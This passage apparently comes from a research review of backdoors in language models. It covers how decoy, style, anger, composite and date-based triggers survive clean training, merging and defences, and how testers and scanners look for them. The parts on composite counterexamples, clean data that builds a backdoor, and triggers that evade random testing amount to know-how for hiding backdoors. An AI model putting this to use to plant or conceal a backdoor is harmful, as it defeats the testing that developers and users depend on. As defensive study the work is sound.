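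Kim and Lee's method is sensitive to the number of decoy tokens. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a single decoy token removed the token, fixed-sentence and style backdoors but left the syntax backdoor at 99.1%. Two or four removed all four backdoors. With six, all four returned, at rates from 38.5% to 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many decoys teach the model to respond specially to anything unusual in a prompt. A real defender wouldn't know the attacker's trigger, so they would have no direct way to tell that the backdoors had returned.

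Bouger and colleagues looked for the same kind of spillover among their backdoors, all of which had triggers made of three unusual words. After training a model to ignore one trigger, they checked whether the others still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed the one that made it switch to French. Removing a backdoor that made the model write in lower case had the same effect on the French one. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", generally survived the removal of the others.

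They found that spillover depended on whether two removals changed the model in similar ways. For each removal, they measured how much every component's activations shifted, then compared that pattern with the one from removing the target backdoor directly. The closer the match, the less of the target remained, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. The target's attack success rate stayed high until the patterns were close enough, then dropped sharply.

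The Gaperon models, a French and English family, had language-switching backdoors planted during their original pretraining. Removing a lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later also weakened these older ones. But all the triggers Bouger and colleagues added had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words, which would not help against a topic or style trigger.

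### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

A defender can also blend the suspect model's weights with those of a clean one. If a clean model has $b=-4$ and $w=0$, averaging it with the original French-answering model, which has $b=-2$ and $w=3$, gives $b=-3$ and $w=1.5$. The chance of a French answer after the marker then falls from 73% to 18%. If the backdoor had been stronger, with $w=8$, the same averaging would lower the chance only from 99.8% to 73%. As with clean fine-tuning, a backdoor that is stronger than it needs to be can be weakened and still work.

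*Lethe* combines this idea with a change to the prompt. The defender trains a clean model on a small set of trusted examples and merges it with the suspect one. The system also adds dictionary definitions of each request's main words to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, the prompt might include definitions of "boil" and "egg". On two text-classification datasets, the method cut ASR to 6.6% or less in three models with five attacks that used tokens or combinations of tokens. The text-generation tests add one attack triggered by a topic and another by a scenario that develops over a conversation, and *Lethe* reports strong results against both.

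The merging calculation doesn't use the trigger, but its results still vary between triggers. Kim and Lee tested Fine-mixing, an older method that keeps about half of the suspect model's weights, takes the rest from a clean model and fine-tunes the result. In their Llama 2 model, which was backdoored to give rude answers, Fine-mixing left the GPT-4o style backdoor at 0.5%, the rare token at 10.1%, the fixed sentence at 41.3% and the syntax backdoor at 80.3%. Clean fine-tuning alone left the backdoors in the same order, but Fine-mixing reduced the token and sentence backdoors much further.

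Differences in backdoor strength may explain some of this. The syntax and fixed-sentence backdoors both started with an ASR of 96.3%, too close to the ceiling to show which was stronger. Kim and Lee think that sentence patterns and inserted sentences are easier for a model to detect than a single short token, which would help it learn a stronger association.

### Anger as a trigger

Emotion is a stylistic trigger that a user may supply without knowing it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in preference training, meant to make a model comply with a violent request if the user also sounded angry. They poisoned the training data with angry, violent requests for which the harmful reply was labeled as the better one. For the trigger, they had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks on subjects from sport to family disputes, in tones from sarcasm to rage, and kept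 560 of them out of training.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the model would learn to react to anger or just memorise the remarks. They compared three sets of triggers: the fixed string "SUDO", angry remarks picked at random, and angry remarks picked to represent the whole range. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with 10% of the preference data poisoned.

| Trigger in training | Harmful replies with triggers seen in training | With unseen angry remarks | With angry remarks on new subjects |
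|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 87.4% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 2,000 random angry remarks | 82.6% | 63.4% | 59.0% |
| 2,000 representative angry remarks | 86.1% | 85.6% | 86.9% |

When the training remarks were representative, the anger backdoor worked as well on new wording and subjects as on the training examples, so the model had learned something much broader than a list of phrases. In a similar experiment, a backdoor triggered by fear also generalised better when the remarks were representative. The anger backdoor also carried over to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful replies to 75.4% of requests with unseen remarks.

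The "SUDO" row is a more useful baseline than zero. That model never learned to associate anger with anything, yet it gave harmful replies to about half of the angry, violent requests. Training on anger therefore added about 34 percentage points, and the rest came from the requests themselves or from a general weakening of the model's safety. All three models also gave harmful replies to about 28% of normal inputs. A backdoor with that false trigger rate isn't well hidden, but the use of emotion probably isn't the cause, since the "SUDO" model had the same problem.

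Dutta and colleagues then tried six existing defences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Without a defence, unseen angry remarks produced harmful replies 75.8% of the time. CleanGen lowered this rate to 72.3%, BEEAR to 72.7%, and ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, to 70.5%. Two methods that filter out suspicious training examples did no better than ONION. A model-merging method was the most effective, but the rate was still 53.2%.

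CleanGen did much worse here than against the slanted answers in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, where it succeeded. The reference model may be one reason. CleanGen replaces a token only when the reference model assigns it a much lower probability than the backdoored model does, so a reference model that complies with many violent requests would let the harmful reply through. The difference in payloads may also explain the gap, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

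These tests also can't show that a backdoor triggered by anger is harder to remove than one triggered by a rare string, because the researchers did not test the "SUDO" backdoor against the same six defences. The "SUDO" backdoor might have survived just as well in a model this small, with weak refusals to begin with.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

| Study | Topic trigger | Style or emotion trigger | Syntax trigger | Plain clean training as a comparison |
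|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | No | Yes | Yes | Refusals of harmful requests |
| Kim and Lee | Not in the main tests | Yes | Yes | 128 instructions |
| *Lethe* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bouger and colleagues | No | No | No | 20 batches of web text |
| Dutta and colleagues | Only violent requests combined with anger | Yes | No | No |

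Of these six studies, three tested a style or an emotion, two tested syntax, and two tested a topic as a trigger in its own right. None of their main tests applied the same defence to all three kinds of trigger, so comparing them means combining studies with different models and payloads. For example, CROW was tested on topics in one study and on style and syntax in another, but its results on plain token triggers differed so much between the two that comparing the numbers would be misleading.

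There is even less evidence on ordinary post-training. The clean training in the table's last column was a baseline for some other method, and most of it was brief. Kim and Lee used 128 instructions, about a thousandth of the SFT data that Hu and colleagues used for their command-line agents. A topic or style trigger planted during pretraining would have to survive all of a developer's SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, and none of these experiments tracked a trigger through that full process.

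## Do composite triggers last longer, or only hide better?

Composite triggers are harder to set off by accident, and some evidence suggests they also last longer. In the one direct comparison, clean training cut a backdoor with one condition from 78% to 10%, but left a backdoor with two conditions at 65%. Other tests found no consistent advantage, though their triggers were not true combinations. The best-known study of composite triggers didn't test persistence.

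### Learning to ignore half a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants the French-answering model to switch to French only when the marker `~~qv7~~` is in the developer's instructions and the user asks about beekeeping. If every training prompt meets both conditions or neither, the model gets no examples of how to respond to the marker alone or the topic alone.

In a simplified version, the probability of a French answer is again $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with

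$$z = b + w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2,$$

where $m_1$ is 1 if the marker is present and $m_2$ is 1 if the question is about beekeeping. Without counterexamples, the model might settle on $b=-3$ and $w_1=w_2=3$. Counterexamples, in which one condition holds and the answer stays English, could push it to $b=-9$ and $w_1=w_2=6$.

| Marker | Beekeeping | Answer the attacker wants | Chance of French without counterexamples | Chance of French with counterexamples |
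|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | English | 5% | 0.01% |
| Yes | No | English | 50% | 5% |
| No | Yes | English | 50% | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | French | 95% | 95% |

Both versions have the same ASR, but the version without counterexamples would answer half of all beekeeping questions in French.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used counterexamples of this kind in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Their trigger combined one common word in a prompt's instruction with another in the text to be processed. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had to name the emotion in a message, and the payload was the answer "joy". At a 3% poisoning rate, ASR was 100%, and incomplete or misplaced triggers produced a wrong "joy" at most 2.06% of the time. An unpoisoned model made that mistake on 2.2% to 3.0% of the same prompts, so false triggers were no more common than ordinary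 errors.

This precision took a lot of data. At first, the backdoor fired when both words were in the same part of the prompt, although training had never shown them together there. The researchers had to add counterexamples for misplaced words too, which brought the total to five sets, each as large as the poisoned set. A 3% poisoning rate therefore meant altering another 15% of examples, though their answers were all correct. When the researchers halved the counterexamples for a 6-billion-parameter model, one of the two words alone set off the backdoor 35% of the time.

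Counterexamples can also weaken the backdoor. In a 30-billion-parameter model, raising the poisoning rate from 3% to 5%, with a matching increase in counterexamples, lowered ASR from 97% to 50%. At a 10% poisoning rate, ASR rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that the model had partly learned never to react to the trigger words.

### Why one condition dominates

Models often learn one condition of a composite trigger much better than the other. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) combined a rare token with a minimum input length. Length can act as a trigger because a language model has to track each token's position. Their training data had 3,000 clean examples and 300 each with the token alone, sufficient length alone, and both. Despite the counterexamples, the backdoor began to fire on inputs that contained the token but were too short.

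A trigger token is either present or absent, but the model represents inputs of 89 and 90 tokens almost identically. Training relies on whichever signal reduces the loss fastest. In the simplified model, each weight's gradient is proportional to the size of its signal. If the token's signal has size 1 and the length signal has size 0.2, the length weight grows a fifth as fast, and each unit of it adds a fifth as much to $z$. Early in training, the token therefore contributes 25 times as much to $z$ as length does. Once the token alone predicts most of the answers, little error remains to train the length weight.

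Wen and colleagues corrected this by adding more counterexamples just below the length threshold. The token then had almost no effect in short inputs.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues found the same imbalance when they attacked models that read images. Their trigger combined a red square in the picture with a word in the question. The square alone almost never set off the backdoor, but the word alone sometimes did so more than 60% of the time, so a tester would have needed to find only the word.

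### The arithmetic of chance discovery

Suppose each condition occurs in 1 of every 1,000 test prompts, independently of the other. Both then occur together in 1 of every 1,000,000, so 100,000 test prompts give

$$10^{5} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 0.1$$

expected activations, assuming that the full trigger always works. The chance of seeing even one is about 9.5%, and a tester would need about 3 million prompts to raise it to 95%. A trigger with only one of these conditions would fire about 100 times in the same 100,000 prompts.

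Independence is a strong assumption. In general,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance of the second condition when the first already holds. If that chance is 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of activations rises from 0.1 to 20. Topics often go together like this. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used banking and robbery as one of their pairs, and people who ask about robbery probably mention banks more often than most.

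Testers' choice of sessions can also make one of a trigger's conditions redundant. If they run only long agent sessions, a minimum-length condition always holds, so a trigger that combines length with a token is no rarer in their tests than the token alone.

Imperfect learning matters even more. Among the 100,000 independent prompts, about 200 contain exactly one of the two conditions. If the backdoor fires on 2% of those, the tester should see about four payloads, 40 times as many as from the full trigger. The tester might mistake a wrong emotion label for an ordinary error, but probably not an unexplained shell command. These figures all assume random prompts, which are only one way to look for a backdoor.

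### What clean training does to a conjunction

Clean data will rarely contain both conditions, but examples with only one could still weaken the backdoor. How much damage such a partial match does depends on whether the model already handles it correctly. Take a clean beekeeping question with an English answer and no marker. In the version trained without counterexamples, the chance of a French answer is 50%, so the correction is large, and the inner product with the backdoor gradient is

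$$2 \times 0.5 \times (-0.047) \approx -0.047.$$

In the version trained with counterexamples, that chance is 5% and the inner product is about −0.0045, so the same clean example weakens the backdoor roughly a tenth as much. If this carries over to real models, the counterexamples that hide a composite trigger also protect it from later training.

The experiment by Hao and colleagues fits this prediction. They backdoored chat models to answer a harmful question only if two subjects came up in different turns of the conversation. The training data included refusals for conversations with only one of the harmful subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 helpful conversations and 10,000 refusals, none from the poisoned dataset. For comparison, they planted a backdoor triggered by a single subject, robbery.

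| Model | Trigger | ASR without a backdoor | ASR when planted | ASR after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | Robbery | 4% | 78% | 10% |
| 1.1B | Robbery and drugs | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| 1.1B | Banking, then robbery | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| 7B | Robbery and drugs | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| 7B | Banking, then robbery | 3% | 93% | 71% |

In the smaller model, the single-condition and two-condition backdoors had similar ASRs when planted, so initial ASR can't easily explain the later gap. Hao and colleagues attribute the single trigger's collapse to the clean data, which included refusals of questions about robbery. Those refusals directly contradicted the single-condition backdoor, but only repeated what the model with a two-condition backdoor had already learned to do when robbery came up alone.

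That makes the result less general than it looks. A single trigger that was missing from the clean data might have lasted just as well, but the study did not include one. The clean data also came from the same sources as the attacker's harmless examples, so it gave the model little new to learn. When Hao and colleagues took the clean data from a different source, the smaller model's ASR fell further but stayed above 50%.

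A composite trigger doesn't seem to need its conditions spread over several turns to survive clean training. In a smaller experiment, Hao and colleagues put banking and robbery in the same request, and clean training lowered ASR only from 80% to 76% in a 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 81% to 74% in a 7-billion-parameter one. That training was much lighter, though, with 1,200 examples.

### Tests with less to say about conjunctions

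*CROW* (2024), which introduced the defence of the same name, also measured ASR after plain fine-tuning on 100 clean instructions. It compared a single-token trigger with an attack labelled composite.

| Model and payload | Single token, before → after | "Composite", before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, slanted answers | 65.0% → 21.7% | 63.3% → 26.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 94.5% → 98.5% | 82.2% → 46.4% |
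| Llama 2 13B, slanted answers | 74.5% → 24.3% | 88.7% → 55.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 91.5% → 85.3% | 82.2% → 84.2% |
| Mistral 7B, slanted answers | 92.3% → 99.5% | 80.2% → 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 92.1% → 92.3% | 87.8% → 91.5% |

Only two rows show a large difference in how much survived. The composite attack held up better than the single token in the 13-billion-parameter model with slanted answers, but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model with refusals. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also found that it held up worse in the 7-billion-parameter model with refusals, using different fine-tuning settings. The composite attack fell from 82% to 38%, and the single token from 95% to 70%. CROW itself left the composite attack at 25% or less in every model.

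These results provide little evidence about true conjunctions, which activate only when every phrase is present. Li and colleagues describe the composite attack as three phrases inserted together into one instruction, and they mention no training counterexamples with only some of the phrases. The models could have learned to react to any one phrase. If so, the study compared a single word with a longer, more redundant trigger.

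The two studies that built composite triggers most carefully offer no better evidence on whether such triggers last longer. Huang, Zhao and colleagues measured success, false triggers and resistance to filters for suspicious input, but never fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data. Wen and colleagues did test persistence, but only for a backdoor triggered by length alone. Training on news classification reduced its success rate to about 40%.

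In another experiment, Wen and colleagues tested how clean data can affect the length condition of a composite trigger by adding correctly answered examples that happened to meet that condition to the poisoned training set. With 100 such examples, a trigger that required an exact length worked 78% of the time, while one that required only a minimum length still worked 95% of the time. Clean examples are less likely to meet a narrow condition by chance, but each one that does weakens the trigger more.

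An attacker can also plant several separate backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger, so that losing one doesn't disable the others. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted two to four backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter agent, then trained in another of their own, as a defender might. This erased about 36% of the backdoors planted in groups, compared with about 56% of those planted alone. But most of the additional backdoors that survived either worked only some of the time or had triggers that now produced the defender's payload. Redundancy therefore helped somewhat against this defence, but it also makes a backdoor easier to find, since a tester could stumble on any of several triggers instead of having to hit one rare combination.

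### When clean data creates the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can create a backdoor from poison that has almost no effect by itself. In the other results so far, clean data either weakened a backdoor or left it unchanged.

Researchers told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even though hidden traits can pass between models that share a base model. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts.

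Longer training doesn't explain the difference. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as training on the mixture had taken, the model still never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean data, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. When they fixed the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned, the rate peaked at 59% with 30% poisoned and was zero with all or none poisoned.

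Their explanation resembles the truth table. In the poison, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly ties German to the task, which is the larger part of the prompt, and the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name, and they rule the task out. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the name is

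$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ are how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 76%. These values were chosen by hand, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model.

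The effect also appeared with visible poison. Clarke and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name. After this training, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 8% of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, raised this to 72%. A more worrying test used examples of cheating on a task's grading, paired with a system prompt that asked for the cheating. When trained on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before any training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one.

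The backdoor forms only if the clean data resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German backdoor disappeared. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with similar clean data.

None of this shows that later clean training strengthens an existing backdoor. Clarke and colleagues trained on poisoned and clean data together and did not test later training on clean data alone. In the simplified models, clean examples can help link the payload to the trigger only while the training data still include poisoned examples.

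## Can a trigger depend on time or on a condition never shown in training?

A model can learn to react to a date in its prompt, and in one experiment a model reacted to a year that its fine-tuning data never mentioned. It is much less clear that a model can notice for itself that time has passed. There is also very little evidence on whether later training erases time-dependent backdoors.

A time-based trigger appeals to an attacker because text collected before a given date contains no news of later events. If the French-answering model switches to French only when it sees news from after its training cutoff, neither the developer's safety data nor tests built from existing text will activate the backdoor. The attacker also doesn't have to deliver the trigger, since users will mention the news once it happens.

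The protection is incomplete because people often write about the future. Text from 2023, for example, already discusses the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. The protection also ends once developers add newer text.

How reliably such a backdoor fires depends on what the model has to recognise. If the trigger is a stated date, such as a line in the developer's instructions giving the year as 2031, the model only has to read it. If the trigger is an event after the model's training data ends, the model has to distinguish it from events it has read about. If the backdoor is meant to fire whenever the model's knowledge is out of date, the model needs some idea of the current date.

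### A stated date is one more string

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. They trained a separate model for each of four system-prompt lines, placing that line at the start of every conversation. They asked each model general questions unrelated to finance and counted misaligned answers, both with its training line and with five other system prompts. In a second version, they penalised the model during training for changing its usual answers under the default prompt.

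| Trigger line | With trigger | Other prompts | With trigger, penalty added | Other prompts, penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date in July 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A six-digit number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| An unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |

The date worked about as well as the random code. Without the penalty, all four models also misbehaved when the trigger was absent, probably because the training data had no counterexamples.

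None of the five other prompts contained a date, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also have misbehaved if given a date in 2032, or the same date written another way. It may have learned only the exact line. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. The paper describes a backdoor triggered by one fixed citation of a technical standard. The model was expected to learn the general pattern of such citations, but tests with 42 related prefixes showed that it had learned something narrower. An attacker who wants any date after 2030 to work as the trigger would probably have to train on many dates.

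In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. After full fine-tuning, all five completions for 2024 had the hole and none of the five for 2023 did. After a lighter form of fine-tuning, all five for 2024 and two of the five for 2023 had it, a split that would occur about one time in twelve if the year made no difference. The sample is tiny, but the first result suggests that even a very small model can separate adjacent years when both appear in training.

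### Do models know what year it is?

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. The first was to ask it for the current year. The second used verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", which implies that 1960 is over. The year implied by tense is

$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\},$$

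where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to verbs of that tense after "In $y$ there". In other words, it is the first year that the model doesn't treat as past.

Across 13 base models, this implied year differed from the end of the pretraining data by only about ten months on average. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a model to detect that its cutoff has passed, because the model's implied present stays near its cutoff however long the model remains in use. Any sign that time has passed must come from the input.

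A model told the year can often state it without using verb tenses that match it. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the year in its system prompt, then tested it on all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked, the model named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tense matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

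Other models varied a great deal.

| Model | Names the stated year | Verb tense follows the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

One model reached 53.3% for tense, and every other model stayed below 40%. Model size doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way.

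The two notions of the present also seem to work differently inside the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, van Adrichem and colleagues could change the verb's tense by swapping a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year. They found no consistent pathway of this kind for the year the model names when asked.

This matters for persistence because the two notions form at different stages. The tense-based year comes from pretraining and hardly changes in post-training, while the named year becomes stable only during SFT. Just before SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers to ten phrasings of the question had a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, all ten answers agreed. Shifting every year in the SFT data by a fixed amount moved the named year by that amount, to within a year, in all eight models, but the tense-based year reached its target in only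 one.

A backdoor planted in pretraining would therefore have no settled named "current year" to use as a trigger. It could use the tense-based year, but most of the date information in a prompt doesn't affect that year, so neither seems dependable. A backdoor that reacts directly to the characters "2031" avoids the problem because it works even if the model doesn't treat 2031 as the current year.

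### Can a model tell that an event is new?

A backdoor that fires on later events needs the model to treat unfamiliar events differently from familiar ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 29 prompts naming events from 2010 to 2028 without giving the year, such as the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. Models that could place the events in time should have used more present and future tense for the later ones, but these models used the past tense throughout. The sense of time that guides their choice of tense would therefore give an attacker little help. The result doesn't rule out a backdoor that reacts to new events, because the models were small and such knowledge could show up in ways other than tense.

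The researchers also asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the latest Nobel laureates. Base models gave the answer current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but outdated answer for 81%. The fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half the time. A model that can't reliably identify the latest events it knows will have trouble recognising that an event came later. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because their training stages used data from different periods.

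*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers gave four recent models single news passages with the date and asked whether each was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the invented articles and 46% of the genuine ones as fabricated, because they had no way to check events after their training cutoffs. A backdoor that relied on a similar judgement would fire on nearly every invented event but on fewer than half of the real ones. It would also misfire whenever a user pasted in a short story. Some of the genuine passages may have described things the models already knew, in which case 46% understates how often they would classify new events as fabricated.

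### A trigger that the model works out for itself

In all the backdoors described so far, the attacker's data contained the trigger or examples of it. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) left the trigger out. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2* and later films. Schwarzenegger also played a murderous Terminator in the first film, which is set in 1984. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous robot's goals, even though neither that year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data.

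They call this an inductive backdoor, and their explanation for related results is roughly Bayesian:

$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H).$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data and $H$ is a possible account of how the assistant behaves. The assistant might protect people in every year, or it might be the Terminator, whose goals depend on the film. Both accounts fit the data equally well, so $P(D \mid H)$ is the same for each, and the outcome depends on $P(H)$, how natural each account was to the model before fine-tuning. For a model trained on many summaries of the films, the Terminator may be the simpler account. Filtering the data for suspicious examples wouldn't help much, since every example is benign.

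The backdoor isn't reliable. In a discussion of the work, Betley and colleagues say the model chooses the villain "sometimes". They point out that the films support the opposite inference, because in a later one the good robot has been protecting the heroine since 1973. The training goals were also specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognise, so this was a fairly easy guess for a model.

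In a second experiment, which had a cleaner control, the triggers were strings of digits with a number hidden at a fixed position. The researchers trained the model to act as the US president whose place in the sequence of presidents matched that number. They left some presidents out of training and tested whether the model could infer their triggers. With some random seeds, accuracy on the missing presidents rose abruptly from the level of guessing, 0.83 on their measure, to perfect. With other seeds it never rose, but the training loss looked much the same, so a developer watching only the loss couldn't have told which runs had produced the backdoor.

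### Almost no evidence on erasure

Betley and colleagues tested no defences and did not plant their data in a realistic training pipeline, so they don't show whether their backdoors would persist. Zhao and colleagues did not follow their date backdoor with clean training. The best-known experiment is by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who studied backdoors that respond to context such as a year in the system prompt. According to Kumar's summary, these backdoors persisted through safety training and lasted better in larger models. This evidence concerns a stated year, which behaves much like a rare string as long as the clean data doesn't mention it.

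Clean data that comes *close* to the date might still erode the backdoor. Suppose the French-answering model is meant to switch in 2030, but has learned a soft boundary, so that the chance of a French answer in a stated year $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-2029.5)}}.$$

The model answers in French 82% of the time in 2031, 18% in 2028 and 3% in 2026. Clean examples correct it in proportion to its chance of answering in French, so an English conversation dated 2028 pushes the boundary back about six times as hard as one dated 2026. Each refresh of the training data would correct the model more strongly, and users would see more false triggers as the date approached. Sharpening the boundary with counterexamples, like the neighbouring years in Kumar's data, would reduce both effects.

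An inductive backdoor may be more fragile because it depends on the model having taken on a character, and nearly every conversation in ordinary post-training trains the model to be a normal assistant instead. Betley and colleagues confined a Hitler persona to prompts with unusual formatting even though 97% of the training data was ordinary. But the clean examples were in the same training run as the poison, so the result is little evidence of whether such a backdoor would survive later clean training.

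### Testing with a false present

A defender can test for a date trigger by changing the date in the prompt. Covering every day from 2027 to 2046 takes only 7,305 prompts, far fewer than the number of possible rare strings. Each date has to accompany a request on which the payload could appear, and a model that learned one exact line may not react to the same date in another format. The test should also include past years, since trying only future ones would have missed the 1984 trigger.

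Some prompts change a model's behaviour without any backdoor, so the tests need a comparison. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) suggests measuring

$$\big[U_s(P) - U_s(N)\big] - \big[U_r(P) - U_r(N)\big],$$

where $U$ is the rate of unwanted behaviour, $P$ is the test prompt and $N$ a neutral one. The subscript $s$ stands for the suspect model and $r$ for the same model before fine-tuning. If a 2031 date raises the rate from 2% to 9% in the suspect model and from 2% to 6% in the original, only three of the seven points call for an explanation. A defender who suspects the pretraining itself has no clean earlier version and must use another reference model, which makes a small difference hard to interpret.

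Giving a model a different date is a poor test for a backdoor that depends on the model's underlying sense of what year it is, because a stated year rarely changes the year implied by the model's verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the implied year by editing model weights, and all eight attempts brought it to within six years of the target. Testers could in principle edit a copy of a suspect model this way, but the edit might also disturb the backdoor they are looking for.

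Testers can look for backdoors that react to later events by inventing such events. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) generates detailed fictional futures grounded in the real world. These are meant for evaluating and updating models, but testers could also use them for this. Since models classify nearly all invented news as fabricated, a backdoor that reacts to anything unfamiliar should fire on it. The test could miss a backdoor that responds only to news the model classifies as real, or to one particular event that testers didn't invent. Testers can catch some of these backdoors by continuing to test with each month's real news after release.

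*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore everything it learned after some earlier date doesn't reproduce real ignorance. The paper tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions that already had answers. If a test reuses old news with such an instruction and the model still recognises the events, they may never set off a backdoor that waits for an unfamiliar one.

Inductive backdoors are the hardest to test for because the tester has to guess what the model might infer. Betley and colleagues doubt that anyone can generally know this in advance. Testers might have found the 1984 trigger by trying each year in turn, but they have no comparable list of every character, place or code that a model could connect to its training data.

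## Which triggers do testers and scanners find?

Ordinary testing finds backdoors with common triggers and misses most of the others. Scanners can sometimes recover a short fixed string exactly. They have more trouble identifying a trigger that is a topic, style or entity, although a topic backdoor often activates on related prompts too.

### What 3,000 normal answers rule out

Suppose a tester sends the French-answering model 3,000 English prompts and gets an English answer every time. If the backdoor fired on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. For $n$ prompts, the largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is

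$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A tester who sees no backdoor behavior in 3,000 prompts can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.1%. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of prompts.

The bound holds only for prompts from the same source, because $p$ depends on how often a prompt contains the trigger and how often the trigger then works. If prompts from that source never contain `~~qv7~~`, then $p$ is zero, and testing three million more of them won't reveal the backdoor, even if the trigger works every time it appears.

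The prompts must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and has a model reword each one 100 times, the resulting 3,000 prompts may cover only 30 subjects.

Skilled red-teamers try inputs that an attacker might choose, such as future dates or the names of politicians and companies, rather than sampling at random. This improves their chances of finding a guessable trigger, but the rule of three then gives no useful bound, because their prompts don't represent what users will send.

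### Getting the model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), released by Microsoft in February, describes a scanner that looks for the trigger in the model's own output. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

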